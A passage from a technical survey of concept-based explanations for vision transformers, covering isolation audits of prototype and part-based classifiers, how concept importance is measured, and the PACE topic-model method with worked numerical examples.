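The altered copies give two measures. Cross-part conflation, Σ|e_n(x_n) − e_n(x)| / Σ|e_n(x)|, measures how much the evidence for a region changes when the rest of the image is removed. Retained evidence, Σ|e_n(x₋ₙ)| / Σ|e_n(x)|, measures how much evidence remains when the region itself is removed. If all the evidence for a region came from that region, conflation would be zero and little evidence would remain.

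Tomczyk and colleagues audited six classifiers with built-in explanations. ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT compare regions with learned examples called prototypes. PDiscoFormer and a method by Zhu and colleagues divide the object into parts. Sum-of-Parts (SOP) encodes groups of patches separately and adds their scores. The table gives the results on CUB, and its retained-evidence figures are for the mean-colour version. The last column is the rank correlation between the contribution a classifier's explanation assigns to a region and the effect of removing that region, where 1 is perfect agreement.

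| Classifier | Normal accuracy | Regions alone | After retraining | Evidence retained | Claimed vs actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 83.7% | 0.17 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 83.7% | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 82.5% | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 66.0% | 0.34 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 85.6% | 0.23 |
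| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 11.6% | 0.04 |

The five part- and prototype-based classifiers lost 33 to 82 percentage points of accuracy when their regions could no longer exchange information. ProtoViT fell almost to the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species. Across three ways of removing a part's pixels, these classifiers retained 62% to 108% of the evidence for that part. The 108% comes from PDiscoFormer with blurring, where the total evidence increased.

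Some of the lost accuracy may be due to unfamiliar input rather than leakage, since a network trained on whole photographs has never processed a wing alone. Retraining partly separates the two explanations. After retraining, PDiscoFormer came within 4 points of its normal accuracy on CUB and was more accurate than the original on photographs of aircraft and cars, so its design can evidently work without leakage. The three prototype methods stayed 29 to 67 points below their normal accuracy on CUB.

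ProtoViT's collapse is also partly due to its design. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) describes subtracting the class token from each patch vector, which deliberately brings in information about the whole image. When Tomczyk and colleagues replaced ProtoViT's small regions with larger parts of the bird, its isolated accuracy rose from 0.7% to 44.8%. They take this as confirmation that the collapse isn't an artefact of the test. A loss of 38 points remains, but about half of the original loss came from the choice of regions.

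The evidence that remains after a part is removed may not all come from the rest of the image, although Tomczyk and colleagues reason that it must. For ProtoViT, removing the rest of the image changed the evidence by only 10%. A score that changes little when either the part or the rest of the image is removed may have a large constant component, because even a blank patch has some similarity to a prototype. Their argument is stronger for ProtoPNet and PDiscoFormer, whose evidence changed by 49% and 43% when the rest of the image was replaced with the mean colour.

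SOP, the exception in the audit, already encodes its groups separately. It lost 5 points of accuracy in isolation, and after retraining its accuracy was 7 points above normal. But its reported contributions correlated least with the effects of removal, at 0.04. Preventing leakage apparently doesn't ensure that an explanation predicts the effect of removing a region.

### A classifier made of isolated parts

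Tomczyk and colleagues also built a classifier, IsoPartFormer, in which leakage between parts cannot occur. It divides the object into six parts without any human annotation, and each part goes through the vision transformer alone. Because some evidence lies in combinations of parts, each of the 15 possible pairs also goes through the last few layers together. The score of class c is then a sum:

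z_c = Σ_k s·w_k·(cos(f_k, P_ck) − 1) + Σ_uv (s′/|E|)·(cos(f_uv, Q_c,uv) − 1)

Here f_k is the vector of part k, P_ck is the learned prototype of that part for class c, and w_k is the share of the object's area that the part covers. The second sum does the same for each pair of parts u and v, where Q denotes the pair prototypes and |E| is the number of pairs. Both s and s′ are learned scales. A cosine similarity is at most 1, so every term is zero or negative, and the model predicts the class whose total is closest to zero.

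On 200 CUB test images, the contributions IsoPartFormer assigned to parts had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effects of removing those parts, compared with at most 0.34 for the other classifiers. Isolating the parts reduced the model's accuracy from 92.6% with full attention to 91.9%. Cross-part conflation was zero, as the design guarantees. About 6% of a part's evidence remained after the part was removed, and this can only come from the blank region left in its place.

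A comparison of successive versions indicates that much of the method's performance comes from isolating the parts. In a simple version with an unmodified vision transformer, isolating the parts raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.85. Further training with full attention instead lowered it to 0.31. In another test, Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part of a bird with the same part from another species. Across the fine-grained datasets, the score for that part then pointed to the new species in 57% to 80% of cases and to the original species in at most 0.5%. The scores of the other parts hardly changed.

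The guarantee covers only the vectors f_k and f_uv in the formula. The outlines of the parts come from patch features of the whole object, and the weight w_k depends on the object's total area, so some information about the rest of the bird can still affect a part's score through its outline and weight. The model also crops each photograph to the object and ignores the background, so its explanations can't show the ocean as evidence for an albatross. The audit shows that the patch maps of a vision transformer already in use are suspect, but this model can't provide better maps for that transformer because it is a new classifier.

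### Context as part of what a patch means

However, a patch often has no clear meaning without its surroundings. A plain blue square of 16 by 16 pixels could be sea, sky or a painted wall. If the network uses the horizon and the bird elsewhere in the image to identify the patch as sea, that information makes the embedding a better description of the patch.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives some support for this view. The study examined thousands of sparse-autoencoder features from every layer of three vision transformers. One feature in the first layer responded to an L-shaped corner inside a single patch, but not to the same corner when the patch grid cut it in two. A feature a few layers later responded to the foreheads of many different animals. A forehead is largely defined by being above the eyes, so a network that couldn't combine patches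 would have trouble finding one.

The reply supports the claim that a patch, seen in context, shows brown feathers, but not the claim that the patch's own pixels are the reason for the match. The isolation audit can help distinguish the two. If context only clarifies what a patch shows, removing the surroundings may change the evidence, but removing the patch should destroy most of it. High conflation is therefore compatible with a legitimate use of context, whereas high retained evidence is harder to justify. If the network infers a hidden wing from the rest of the bird, much as a person would, then the rest of the bird is the evidence and the map marks the wrong place.

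A concept can be most active at a patch that has little to do with what caused it. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, studied sparse-autoencoder features in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They named one feature "despair". In an image of spilled pills, it was most active at an irrelevant background patch. Another feature seemed to represent the number three, but its most active patches had no obvious connection with one another. When they traced its activity back to the input, they found three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third.

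Their method traces a feature's activity backwards through the layers and attributes a share of it to each input patch. To check the result, they started from a blank image and restored the patches in order of their share, largest first, measuring how quickly the feature became active again. In most layers, it recovered faster than when they restored the patches where the feature was most active. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, describes a "roaring face" feature that needs eyes and a nose together, although an open mouth would be the obvious guess. An explanation could reasonably show two maps for each concept, one of where it matches and one of which patches produce the match.

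### Which embeddings the classifier can use

The other premise, that the classifier uses the embedding, can fail. In a standard 12-layer vision transformer, the class token determines the label, and it last receives information from the patch embeddings that leave layer 11. Layer 12 also produces 196 new patch embeddings, but the network discards them. Changing them would not affect the label, and during training the label provides no signal about what they should contain.

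A method that takes patch embeddings from the last layer of such a network therefore explains vectors that do not affect the decision. These vectors may still be informative, since they come from the same image and weights, but they are only correlated with the label. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) uses the second-to-last layer for this reason. DINOv2 is an exception because its classification layer receives the average of the last layer's patch embeddings along with the class token.

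PACE combines patch embeddings with the class token's attention weights for each patch in the final layer. Those weights apply to the embeddings that enter the layer. In a 12-layer network, these are the outputs of layer 11, so combining the weights with the outputs of layer 12 would pair each weight with the wrong embedding.

Even in a layer whose embeddings reach the class token, a patch's resemblance to a class can be misleading. A common shortcut is to apply the classification layer to each patch embedding as if it were the class token, which gives each patch a score for a class such as "elephant". Schaffer and colleagues computed maps of these scores for dozens of networks and counted the images in which patches on the object scored higher on average than patches in the background. The share was 98.4% for one standard ViT-Base and 6.4% for a ViT-Base trained with a different optimisation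 method. For DeiT-S, a smaller vision transformer with a different training procedure, it was 1.4%, so the background almost always scored higher on average than the object. All the classifiers were accurate, so poor recognition was not the cause.

They also proved that this can happen without any difference in the task or the architecture. For a simple classification problem, a one-layer transformer can implement the best possible rule with infinitely many settings of its weights. Some give higher scores to the object and others to the background. All of them produce the same labels, so correct labels don't guarantee a meaningful map. This also weakens the conclusion that Shi and colleagues drew from background patches resembling the class token. The resemblance may come partly from how the network happens to represent the background, and not only from object information that has moved there.

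Using an earlier layer doesn't solve the problem. Early embeddings contain less information from other patches, but the model still has many layers to apply before it predicts the label. In the middle layers, information about the class may be spread across the patches. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that in CLIP, ordinary patch embeddings from the middle layers predicted an image's class better than the class token did, and that the class token overtook them only in the final layers. Middle-layer embeddings therefore contain information that the classifier is likely to need, but much of it is about the whole image.

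In large networks, the class token may take little from the patches even in the final layer. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. They let the class token in the final layer draw on only the patches or only the registers, and compared each result with its normal output. The comparison excluded what the class token carries over from the previous layer. In the two smaller networks, with 21 and 86 million parameters, the patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly. In the two larger ones the agreement broke down, and in the largest, with 1.1 billion parameters, the registers reproduced the output better than the patches did.

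For one image in the largest network, the attention map over the patches looked clean and well placed after registers had removed the stray bright spots. But the vector the class token obtained from those patches had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the token's full output, so the map now described a contribution essentially unrelated to the result.

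## Weighing concepts within one image

At the image level, an explanation replaces a concept's 196 patch scores with a single number. Papers call this number a weight, a score or a contribution. It can measure the concept's presence in the image, its importance for the prediction, or its reconstruction share, which is how much of the classifier's internal vectors the concept accounts for when a method rebuilds those vectors from concepts.

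### Three numbers for the same grass

Suppose a close-up of a finch is 0.6 grass and 0.4 red beak, and the classification layer is linear, with weights for "finch" of 0.1 for grass and 2.0 for red beak. Grass then contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the finch score and the beak contributes 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.80, so grass accounts for about 7% of the score even though it makes up 60% of the image.

A concept's share of the reconstruction can be different again. The internal vector is 0.6 times the grass vector plus 0.4 times the beak vector. If the grass vector has length 3 and the beak vector length 1, the two pieces have lengths 1.8 and 0.4, so grass accounts for 82% of their combined length. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) similarly warn that a grass concept may be needed to describe the network's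 response to a photograph of a St Bernard without being crucial to the label.

Even the 7% overstates grass's effect on this prediction. Suppose the class with the next-highest score is "sparrow", with weights of 0.1 for grass and 0.5 for red beak. Grass adds 0.06 to both scores, so it does not separate the two classes. The finch score is 0.60 higher, entirely because of the red beak.

Suppose we also add 5 to the grass weight of every class. Grass now contributes 3.06 to the finch score, or 79% of it, but the label and all the class probabilities are unchanged because every class's score has risen by the same 3.0. A concept's contribution to one class's score therefore doesn't tell us how much it affected the decision. To measure the effect of concept k on the choice between two classes, we multiply its amount in the image by the difference between the two classes' weights for it.

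Real classifiers share concepts between classes. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) explained a classifier of 50 kinds of animal and found a grass texture that was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Grass may help to distinguish these three from other animals but be of little use for telling a rabbit from a squirrel.

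### A contribution to the reconstruction

Reconstruction share and importance are easy to confuse when an explanation lists named concepts with percentages. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, produce such lists for single images. Their method asks a language model for 25 phrases per class, such as "pointy ears", and uses CLIP to score how well each phrase fits each position in the training images. It then learns one vector per phrase, so that the scores times the vectors approximate the classifier's internal vectors. For a new image, it keeps the learned vectors, computes new coefficients and gives concept k the contribution

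ĉ_k = ‖Ŝ_k‖·‖W_k‖ / Σ_i ‖Ŝ_i‖·‖W_i‖

where Ŝ_k lists the coefficients of concept k at all positions, W_k is its vector, and ‖·‖ is length. The numerator is the size of the concept's part of the reconstruction, and the denominator makes the contributions sum to one.

This formula uses nothing from the classification layer. If we replaced that layer with one that separates indoor from outdoor scenes, "pointy ears" would keep the same contribution. Akash and colleagues define ĉ_k as a share of the reconstruction, but they also introduce the list as the named concepts the model used, which we can't conclude from the formula.

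The contribution also depends on how concentrated a concept is across positions, so it isn't a pure measure of presence. A coefficient of 1 at one position gives a length of 1, whereas 0.1 at each of ten positions gives 0.32. The concentrated concept therefore gets about three times the contribution of the diffuse one, though their coefficients have the same total.

The paper's results show how much the two quantities can differ. When Akash and colleagues applied the method to the patch embeddings of a vision transformer, the rebuilt embeddings preserved 98% of the predictions. Removing the main concepts had almost no effect, even though the contributions would still have summed to one, partly because the class token kept the information it had already gathered.

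### From 196 patches to one number

Presence also depends on how a method combines the patches. If φ_jk is the degree to which patch j belongs to concept k, and a_j is the class token's attention weight on that patch, the common choices for J patches are the mean (1/J)Σ_j φ_jk, the maximum max_j φ_jk, and the attention-weighted sum Σ_j a_j φ_jk. In PACE, Wang and colleagues use an attention-weighted sum and treat attention as a count of patches.

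The mean, attention-weighted sum and maximum of a concept's patch scores can differ widely for one photograph. Suppose the red beak completely fills 4 of the 196 patches and those patches receive half of the class token's attention. The mean is then 0.02, the attention-weighted sum is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.

The mean would also be 0.02 if every patch had a faint trace of red beak, so it cannot distinguish a small clear object from a weak response everywhere. The maximum would be 1 whether the beak is distant or fills the frame. An attention-weighted sum of 0.5 could come from a small region with a lot of attention or a large region with little. This sum does not measure importance, even though it uses attention, because an attention weight only sets how much of a patch's value vector goes into the class token, and that vector may raise the class score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

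Goldberg and colleagues compared several of these choices in work first published in December 2025. They tested how well each detects whether an image contains a concept, again with a language model that accepts images. For each concept and each way of combining patches, they chose the best layer and threshold on separate images. The table shows F1 scores on three photograph collections. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

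| What the detector uses | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random patch or token | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Class token | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Mean of all patches | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| The model's answer to a direct question | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Strongest patch | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The strongest patch performed best on all three. This fits Goldberg and colleagues' finding that only the top 5% to 10% of patches inside an object, which they call SuperActivators, signal the concept reliably. A lower threshold included more of the object but also produced too many false matches.

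The threshold has to be strict because each image has 196 patches. If 1% of patches in beakless images exceeded the threshold, and patches were independent, 86% of those images would have at least one such patch.

Goldberg and colleagues trace the small group of high scores to attention. They analyse an attention head that compares patches by their score s for one concept and writes the result back along the same direction:

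s_i(new) = s_i + λ Σ_j α_ij s_j, where α_ij = softmax_j(γ s_i s_j)

Here λ and γ are positive strengths. A patch with a high score attends mostly to other patches with high scores, so it gains more than the rest. For example, suppose λ = γ = 1 and, of 100 patches, 98 score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2. After one step the scores are about 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73, so the gap between the bottom two values has grown from 1 to 1.13 and the gap between the top two to 1.57. After enough steps, attention concentrates on the most extreme patches and the relative differences among the high scores fade, but real networks seem to stop before then.

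This theory assumes that a few patches are already ahead and does not explain why. Sparse-autoencoder features are an exception to the pattern. For these features, detection was about equally good over a wide range of thresholds, possibly because their training already suppresses weak responses.

Image-level weights are somewhat hard to interpret because the best evidence that grass is present comes from a few patches, which contain almost no information about how much grass there is. The mean patch score does measure an amount, but it includes all the patches whose scores are mostly noise. "This image contains grass" is therefore a safer claim than "this image is 0.6 grass", and neither is a claim about how important the grass is.

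### Measuring importance

To measure importance, we have to involve the part of the classifier that comes after the chosen layer. Let z_k be the amount of concept k in the image, and let y(z) be the class score computed from the vector rebuilt from all K amounts. Four measures are common:

- Gradient times activation, z_k·∂y/∂z_k, multiplies the amount of the concept by the rate at which the score responds to it.
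- Removal, y(z) − y(z with z_k = 0), is the drop in the score when the concept disappears.
- The Shapley value, Σ_S [|S|!(K − |S| − 1)!/K!]·[v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)], runs over all sets S of the other concepts. Here v(S) is the score when only the concepts in S keep their amounts. The result is the concept's average effect over every order in which we could add the concepts.
- The total Sobol index, E[Var(Y | M_other)] / Var(Y), multiplies every amount by its own random number M between 0 and 1 and records the score Y. It is the share of the variation in Y that remains, on average, when the random numbers of all the other concepts are fixed.

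These methods adapt older ways of measuring the importance of pixels and other inputs, as *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out for several of them. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) brought in the Sobol index because gradients in deep networks are noisy, and *FACE* (2025) still uses it.

For the finch, gradient times activation, removal and the Shapley value all give 0.06 for grass and 0.80 for the beak. Fel and colleagues proved in 2023 that the first two, among others, rank concepts in the best possible order when the concepts describe the vector that a linear classification layer receives. In a standard vision transformer, that vector is the class token, so concepts with this guarantee have no patch map. At least one more attention layer lies between the patch embeddings and the classification layer, so the measures can give different weights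 to concepts taken from those embeddings.

Even in the linear case, the gradient alone is not enough to measure how much a concept contributes to an image's score. The gradient for the beak is 2.0 whether the photograph contains a large beak or none.

For the finch score, the Sobol index is 0.006 for grass and 0.994 for the beak. In a linear model, the index depends on the squares of the contributions, so it exaggerates the difference between them and ignores their signs. A beak that lowered the finch score by 0.80 would get the same 0.994.

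Measuring a concept's importance by removing it requires deciding what replaces it. If the amounts are proportions that must sum to one, removing the grass leaves an image that is all beak. The finch score then rises from 0.86 to 2.0, so grass appears to have contributed −1.14, rather than the 0.06 it contributes when the beak keeps its original amount. An explanation that reports importance by removal should therefore state whether the other concepts kept their amounts.

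A concept can be removed from either the pixels or the internal vector. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) remove it from the internal vector by subtracting z_k times the concept's vector. They compared this with blacking out, blurring or otherwise altering the corresponding part of a collage. For DINOv2, an index of how far the altered vectors lay from real ones was 0.65 after subtraction and between 1.06 and 1.71 after changes to the pixels. Subtraction therefore seems less likely to produce an input unlike anything the network has processed, although the study explained similarity between images, not class labels.

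Shapley values don't depend on any one order of removal, but they take a lot of computation because 25 concepts have about 34 million subsets, and 100 have about 10³⁰. *Instance-wise or Class-wise* (2021) notes that practical methods use approximations and warns that these may break some of the properties that make Shapley values attractive. Two of these properties are that the values add up to the total being divided and that a concept that never changes anything gets zero.

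Shapley values also depend on the quantity they divide among the concepts. Yeh and colleagues divide "completeness", the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores alone, on a scale where guessing is 0 and the classifier's own accuracy is 1. Completeness describes a whole dataset or class, so their method, ConceptSHAP, gives "red beak" the same importance in every finch photograph, even one where a leaf hides the beak.

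Measures computed for each image can reveal such cases. In the 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues grouped photographs by their most important concept. For "lemon", peel texture ranked first in 90% of the photographs, and the classifier misclassified an orange with a similar texture as a lemon. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the classifier was right only 40% of the time.

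### Combinations and arrangement

Any list with one number per concept leaves out how concepts work together. Suppose a score depends on a red beak and a striped wing, and the photograph contains both in full. In one classifier the score is 1 only if both are present, with the formula z₁z₂. In another, either is enough, with the formula z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂. The measures give each concept the following importance:

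| Measure | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 0 |
| Removal | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.57 | 0.57 |

These two classifiers have the same Shapley values and the same Sobol indices, although only one would fail on a bird with a hidden wing. Removal distinguishes them, but it gives both concepts zero for the second classifier, as it would if the classifier ignored them. The total Sobol indices sum to 1.14, and a sum above 1 indicates that the concepts interact, but not how.

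A more extreme case adapts an example from Yeh and colleagues. Let the score be 1 when exactly one of the two concepts is present and 0 otherwise, and let each concept appear in half the images at random. Neither concept alone predicts the score better than guessing, but together they determine it. ConceptSHAP gives each a value of 0.5. For a single photograph that contains both, each concept's Shapley value for the score is 0, because adding it first raises the score by 1 and adding it second lowers the score by 1. These zeros are correct averages, but they describe the classifier poorly because its score depends entirely on these two concepts.

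Scores for pairs would recover some of this, as in IsoPartFormer, which has a separate term for each of its 15 pairs of parts. But 100 concepts form 4,950 pairs, far more than a person will read for one photograph.

Image-level weights also lose the arrangement of the patches. If two patches swap places but keep their concept assignments and attention weights, the mean, the maximum and the attention-weighted sum stay the same. A bird with its beak on its head and one with its beak on its tail could therefore have the same concept weights. In a vision transformer, moving a patch also changes its embedding, because its position embedding and neighbours change. A concept may therefore capture some of the arrangement, for example by matching only beaks next to eyes, but the weights don't show which concepts do this.

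Roberts and colleagues found the same limit in collages of four small pictures. They took pairs of collages with different pictures and exchanged the corresponding concept vectors. In most cases, this reproduced the original similarity to within about 10%. They note that full recovery was impossible because the concepts don't encode where a picture is in the collage.

The loss also affects conclusions about what a network represents. If a linear classifier can't detect which way a pedestrian is facing from the average of all patch vectors, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) concludes only that individual patches don't encode the direction in a simple form. The information could still lie in how the patches are arranged. Averaging the patches within separate regions, such as the right side of the image, preserves some of this information.

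Whole-image weights also don't show which concepts occur in the same place. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) look for concepts that belong together, such as a turtle and its shell, by checking whether they are active in the same patches. They point out that image-level weights could make "field" and "cow" appear related merely because cows are often photographed in fields.

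## One probabilistic model for all three levels

PACE, the 2024 method of Wang and colleagues, fits one probabilistic model in which the three levels depend on each other. When a patch's concept is uncertain, the model can favour concepts that are common elsewhere in the photograph, and it adjusts the concepts as patch assignments change. The simplest alternative is to cluster the patches of a whole dataset, assign each patch in a photograph to its nearest cluster, and average the assignments, with each step treating the previous step's results as fixed.

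### Topics, documents and words

The structure comes from the topic model, a method for sorting collections of text. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) describes an imaginary procedure that could have produced the documents. A topic is a list of probabilities for all the words in the vocabulary, so a finance topic gives high probabilities to "bank" and "loan". For each document, the procedure draws a set of proportions, such as 70% finance and 30% sport. For each word, it draws a topic according to those proportions and then a word from that topic. We observe only the words, so fitting the model means finding topics and proportions that make those words probable.

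Replacing documents with photographs and words with patches gives the three levels of PACE:

| Topic model | PACE | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, shared by the collection | Dataset-level concept | μ_k, Σ_k |
| Proportion of a topic in one document | Image-level weight | θ_mk |
| Topic of one word | Patch-level assignment | φ_mjk |
| Word | Patch embedding | e_mj |

Two older text models show why the middle level matters. One gives every document exactly one topic, so our whole albatross photograph would be labeled "ocean background". The other allows several topics but stores a separate list of proportions for each training document, so it has no natural way to handle a new document, and its number of parameters grows with the collection. Blei and colleagues avoid both problems by drawing each document's proportions from one shared distribution, the Dirichlet, which produces lists of non-negative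 numbers that sum to one. An explanation method also needs to handle new inputs, because the photograph it explains is usually new.

Topic models ignore the order of words. PACE inherits this assumption, which is why its image weights lose the arrangement of the patches.

In a footnote to the 2003 paper, Blei and colleagues make "no epistemological claims" about topics beyond their usefulness for representing distributions over words. The same caution applies to a Gaussian that someone has named "brown feather".

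Computer vision researchers began applying topic models to photographs in 2005. They grouped small patches into a fixed vocabulary of "visual words" and treated each photograph as a document. PACE doesn't need a vocabulary, because it replaces each topic's list of word probabilities with a Gaussian over embeddings. A full covariance matrix in 768 dimensions has 295,296 distinct entries, so 100 concepts require about 30 million parameters, roughly a third as many as ViT-Base has.

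### How the model produces a photograph

PACE's imaginary procedure for image m has five steps:

1. Draw the concept weights θ_m from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α.
2. For each patch j, draw one concept z_mj with probabilities θ_m.
3. Draw the patch's embedding e_mj from that concept's Gaussian, J·a_mj times. Here J is the number of patches and a_mj is the class token's attention weight on patch j in the last layer, averaged over the attention heads.
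4. Draw the classifier's predicted label ŷ_m from a linear model. Its input is z̄_m, the share of patches that drew each concept.
5. For the image and a randomly altered copy, draw a variable that indicates whether the two come from the same original.

The classifier computes its embeddings and label from pixels and does not follow this procedure. The procedure only defines which combinations of concepts, weights and assignments would make the observed embeddings and label probable.

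Step 3 treats attention as a count. If all 196 patches receive equal attention, each counts once, but a patch with 20% of the attention counts as about 39 patches. Fractional counts are possible because PACE raises the Gaussian probability of the embedding to the power w = J·a instead of performing the draws.

The same research group applied this idea to text in *Variational Language Concepts for Interpreting Foundation Language Models* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2024). Their method, VALC, explains language models through concepts at the level of the dataset, the document and the word. They observe that words such as "the" tend to get little attention and so have little influence on the concepts, whereas with ordinary topic models someone has to remove these words first.

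The equivalent in photographs would be to give dull patches less weight. However, some vision transformers store global information in background patches. These patches show up as bright spots in attention maps, so they could count as much as dozens of ordinary patches and pull a concept's centre towards vectors that describe the whole image.

### Working back from the embeddings

Explaining a photograph means finding the probabilities of its hidden concept weights and patch assignments, given the observed data. The patches share one set of weights, so the exact answer involves every combination of assignments. With 100 concepts and 196 patches, there are 10³⁹² combinations.

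PACE uses a variational approximation, which replaces the exact distribution with a simpler one:

q(θ_m, z_m) = q(θ_m | γ_m) · Π_j q(z_mj | φ_mj)

The first factor is a Dirichlet with K adjustable numbers γ_m, and each of the others is a list of K probabilities φ_mj for one patch. The approximation treats patches as independent, so it loses information about how they depend on each other. Suppose two blue patches must be either both sea or both sky. The exact distribution can represent this, but the approximation can only give each patch its own probabilities, such as one half for sea and one half for sky.

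To find good values for γ and φ, PACE maximises a quantity L called the evidence lower bound. In general, the log probability of the observations equals L plus a measure of how far q is from the exact distribution. That measure is never negative, so L can't exceed the log probability. PACE's L is the sum of three parts.

The embedding part, L_e, contains Σ_jk φ_jk·w_j·log N(e_j; μ_k, Σ_k), where N is the Gaussian density. This sum is high when patches are assigned to concepts whose Gaussians fit their embeddings. L_e also includes two penalties, one for image weights that differ from the Dirichlet prior and one for patch assignments that differ from the image weights. The second penalty shifts an ambiguous patch's assignment towards concepts found elsewhere in the image.

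The label term is L_f ≈ η_ŷ·φ̄ − log Σ_n exp(η_n·φ̄), where ŷ is the classifier's predicted label, φ̄ is the unweighted average of the patch assignments, and η_n contains the learned weights for class n, one per concept. L_f is high when a linear model can recover the predicted label from φ̄. Because L_f depends on ŷ, PACE uses the predicted label as an input, which matters for testing its explanations.

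The stability part compares the image with its altered copy:

L_s ≈ β·(φ̄∘φ̄′) − log Σ_f exp(β·(φ̄∘φ̄_f))

The symbol ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry, φ̄′ belongs to the copy, β holds learned weights, and f runs over other images. L_s rises when the copy's concepts are similar to the original's and the other images' concepts are different. The other images can include photographs of the same species, so L_s can penalise two albatross photographs for sharing "ocean background", even though the dataset level is meant to find shared concepts.

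### The updates

PACE improves L by adjusting one group of quantities at a time. With the counts w_j from the procedure above, the updates for one image are:

- φ_jk ∝ exp[Ψ(γ_k) + w_j·log N(e_j; μ_k, Σ_k) + g_k/J]
- γ_k = α_k + Σ_j w_j·φ_jk

The first update assigns a patch to concepts that are common in the image and close to the patch's embedding. Ψ is the digamma function, which is roughly a logarithm for large values. The term g_k combines the effects of the label and the altered copy. Its label part is η_ŷk − Σ_n p_n·η_nk, where p_n is the linear model's current probability for class n. This part is zero when the model predicts the label with certainty.

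The second update computes γ_k by adding the number of virtual patches that belong to concept k to the prior α_k. Dividing each γ_k by the total over all concepts gives the image weights θ. VALC restricts the same sum to neighbouring words to get weights for a phrase. In an image, summing over the patches of a wing would give weights for the wing, a level between patch and image.

The dataset-level concepts then move to fit their patches, with sums over all images:

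- μ_k = Σ_mj φ_mjk·w_mj·e_mj / Σ_mj φ_mjk·w_mj
- Σ_k = Σ_mj φ_mjk·w_mj·(e_mj − μ_k)(e_mj − μ_k)ᵀ / Σ_mj φ_mjk·w_mj

These are a weighted mean and a weighted covariance. During training, PACE alternates between the image updates and the concept updates, and learns η and β by gradient methods. To explain a new photograph, it keeps the concepts fixed and repeats the first two updates until their values converge.

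The covariance update can fail for rare concepts. The Gaussian density requires the inverse of each concept's covariance matrix, but with 768 dimensions, this inverse doesn't exist for a concept supported by fewer than 769 patches. To avoid this, VALC pulls each estimate towards a default value, most strongly for concepts with little data. It also keeps running averages so that it can learn from small batches of documents.

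### One round by hand

Suppose an image has four patches, each embedding e is a single number, and the two concepts have means 0 and 4, both with variance 1. The prior is 0.5 for each concept, the starting weights are equal, and we leave out the label and the altered copy. Equal starting weights make the Ψ terms cancel, so the log odds in favour of concept 1 are (w/2)·[(e − 4)² − e²] = w·(8 − 4e).

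| Patch | Embedding | Attention | Count w | Log odds | Share of concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 | −14.4 | 0.00 |

Patch 2 is farther from the centre of concept 1 than patch 1 is, but it has a higher share because it receives twice the attention. A patch with no attention would have log odds of zero whatever its embedding, so its assignment would depend only on the image's overall weights. The patch-level map is therefore least informative where the class token's attention is low.

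For the image weights, concept 1 receives 0.5 + 0.37 + 0.77 + 0.20 + 0.00 = 1.84, and concept 2 receives 3.16. Dividing by the total of 5 gives weights of 0.37 and 0.63. Concept 2 therefore has the larger weight, although concept 1 has the larger plain average of the assignments (0.59 versus 0.41). Patch 4 causes this difference because it counts as 2.4 patches in the weights but as one patch in the average.

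The disagreement matters because PACE displays the concept weights to the reader but feeds the averages to its label model. Suppose the label model's weights are (2, 0) for "albatross" and (0, 2) for "gull". It gives "albatross" a probability of 59% from the averages, but would give 37% from the displayed weights. A reader who explains the label by the concept with the largest displayed weight would pick the wrong concept.

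Repeating the two image updates with the concepts fixed narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. The weights settle at about 0.34 and 0.66, and the averages at about 0.51 and 0.49.

If this were the only image in the dataset, the concept updates after the first round would move the means from 0 to 1.01 and from 4 to 3.32, and shrink the variances to 0.22 and 0.32. Patch 4 provides 2.40 of the 2.66 virtual patches in concept 2, so it largely determines that concept's new mean.

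### Differences between the model and its printed formulas

The updates in PACE's paper use the attention weight a where the procedure requires the count J·a. With the assignments fixed, this does not change μ or Σ, because J cancels, but it does change φ and γ. It is also unclear whether attention should enter both φ and γ. The table gives the first-round results for concept 1 under four versions of the updates.

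| Attention in φ and γ | Shares of patches 1 to 4 | Image weight | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| J·a in both, as above | 0.92, 0.96, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
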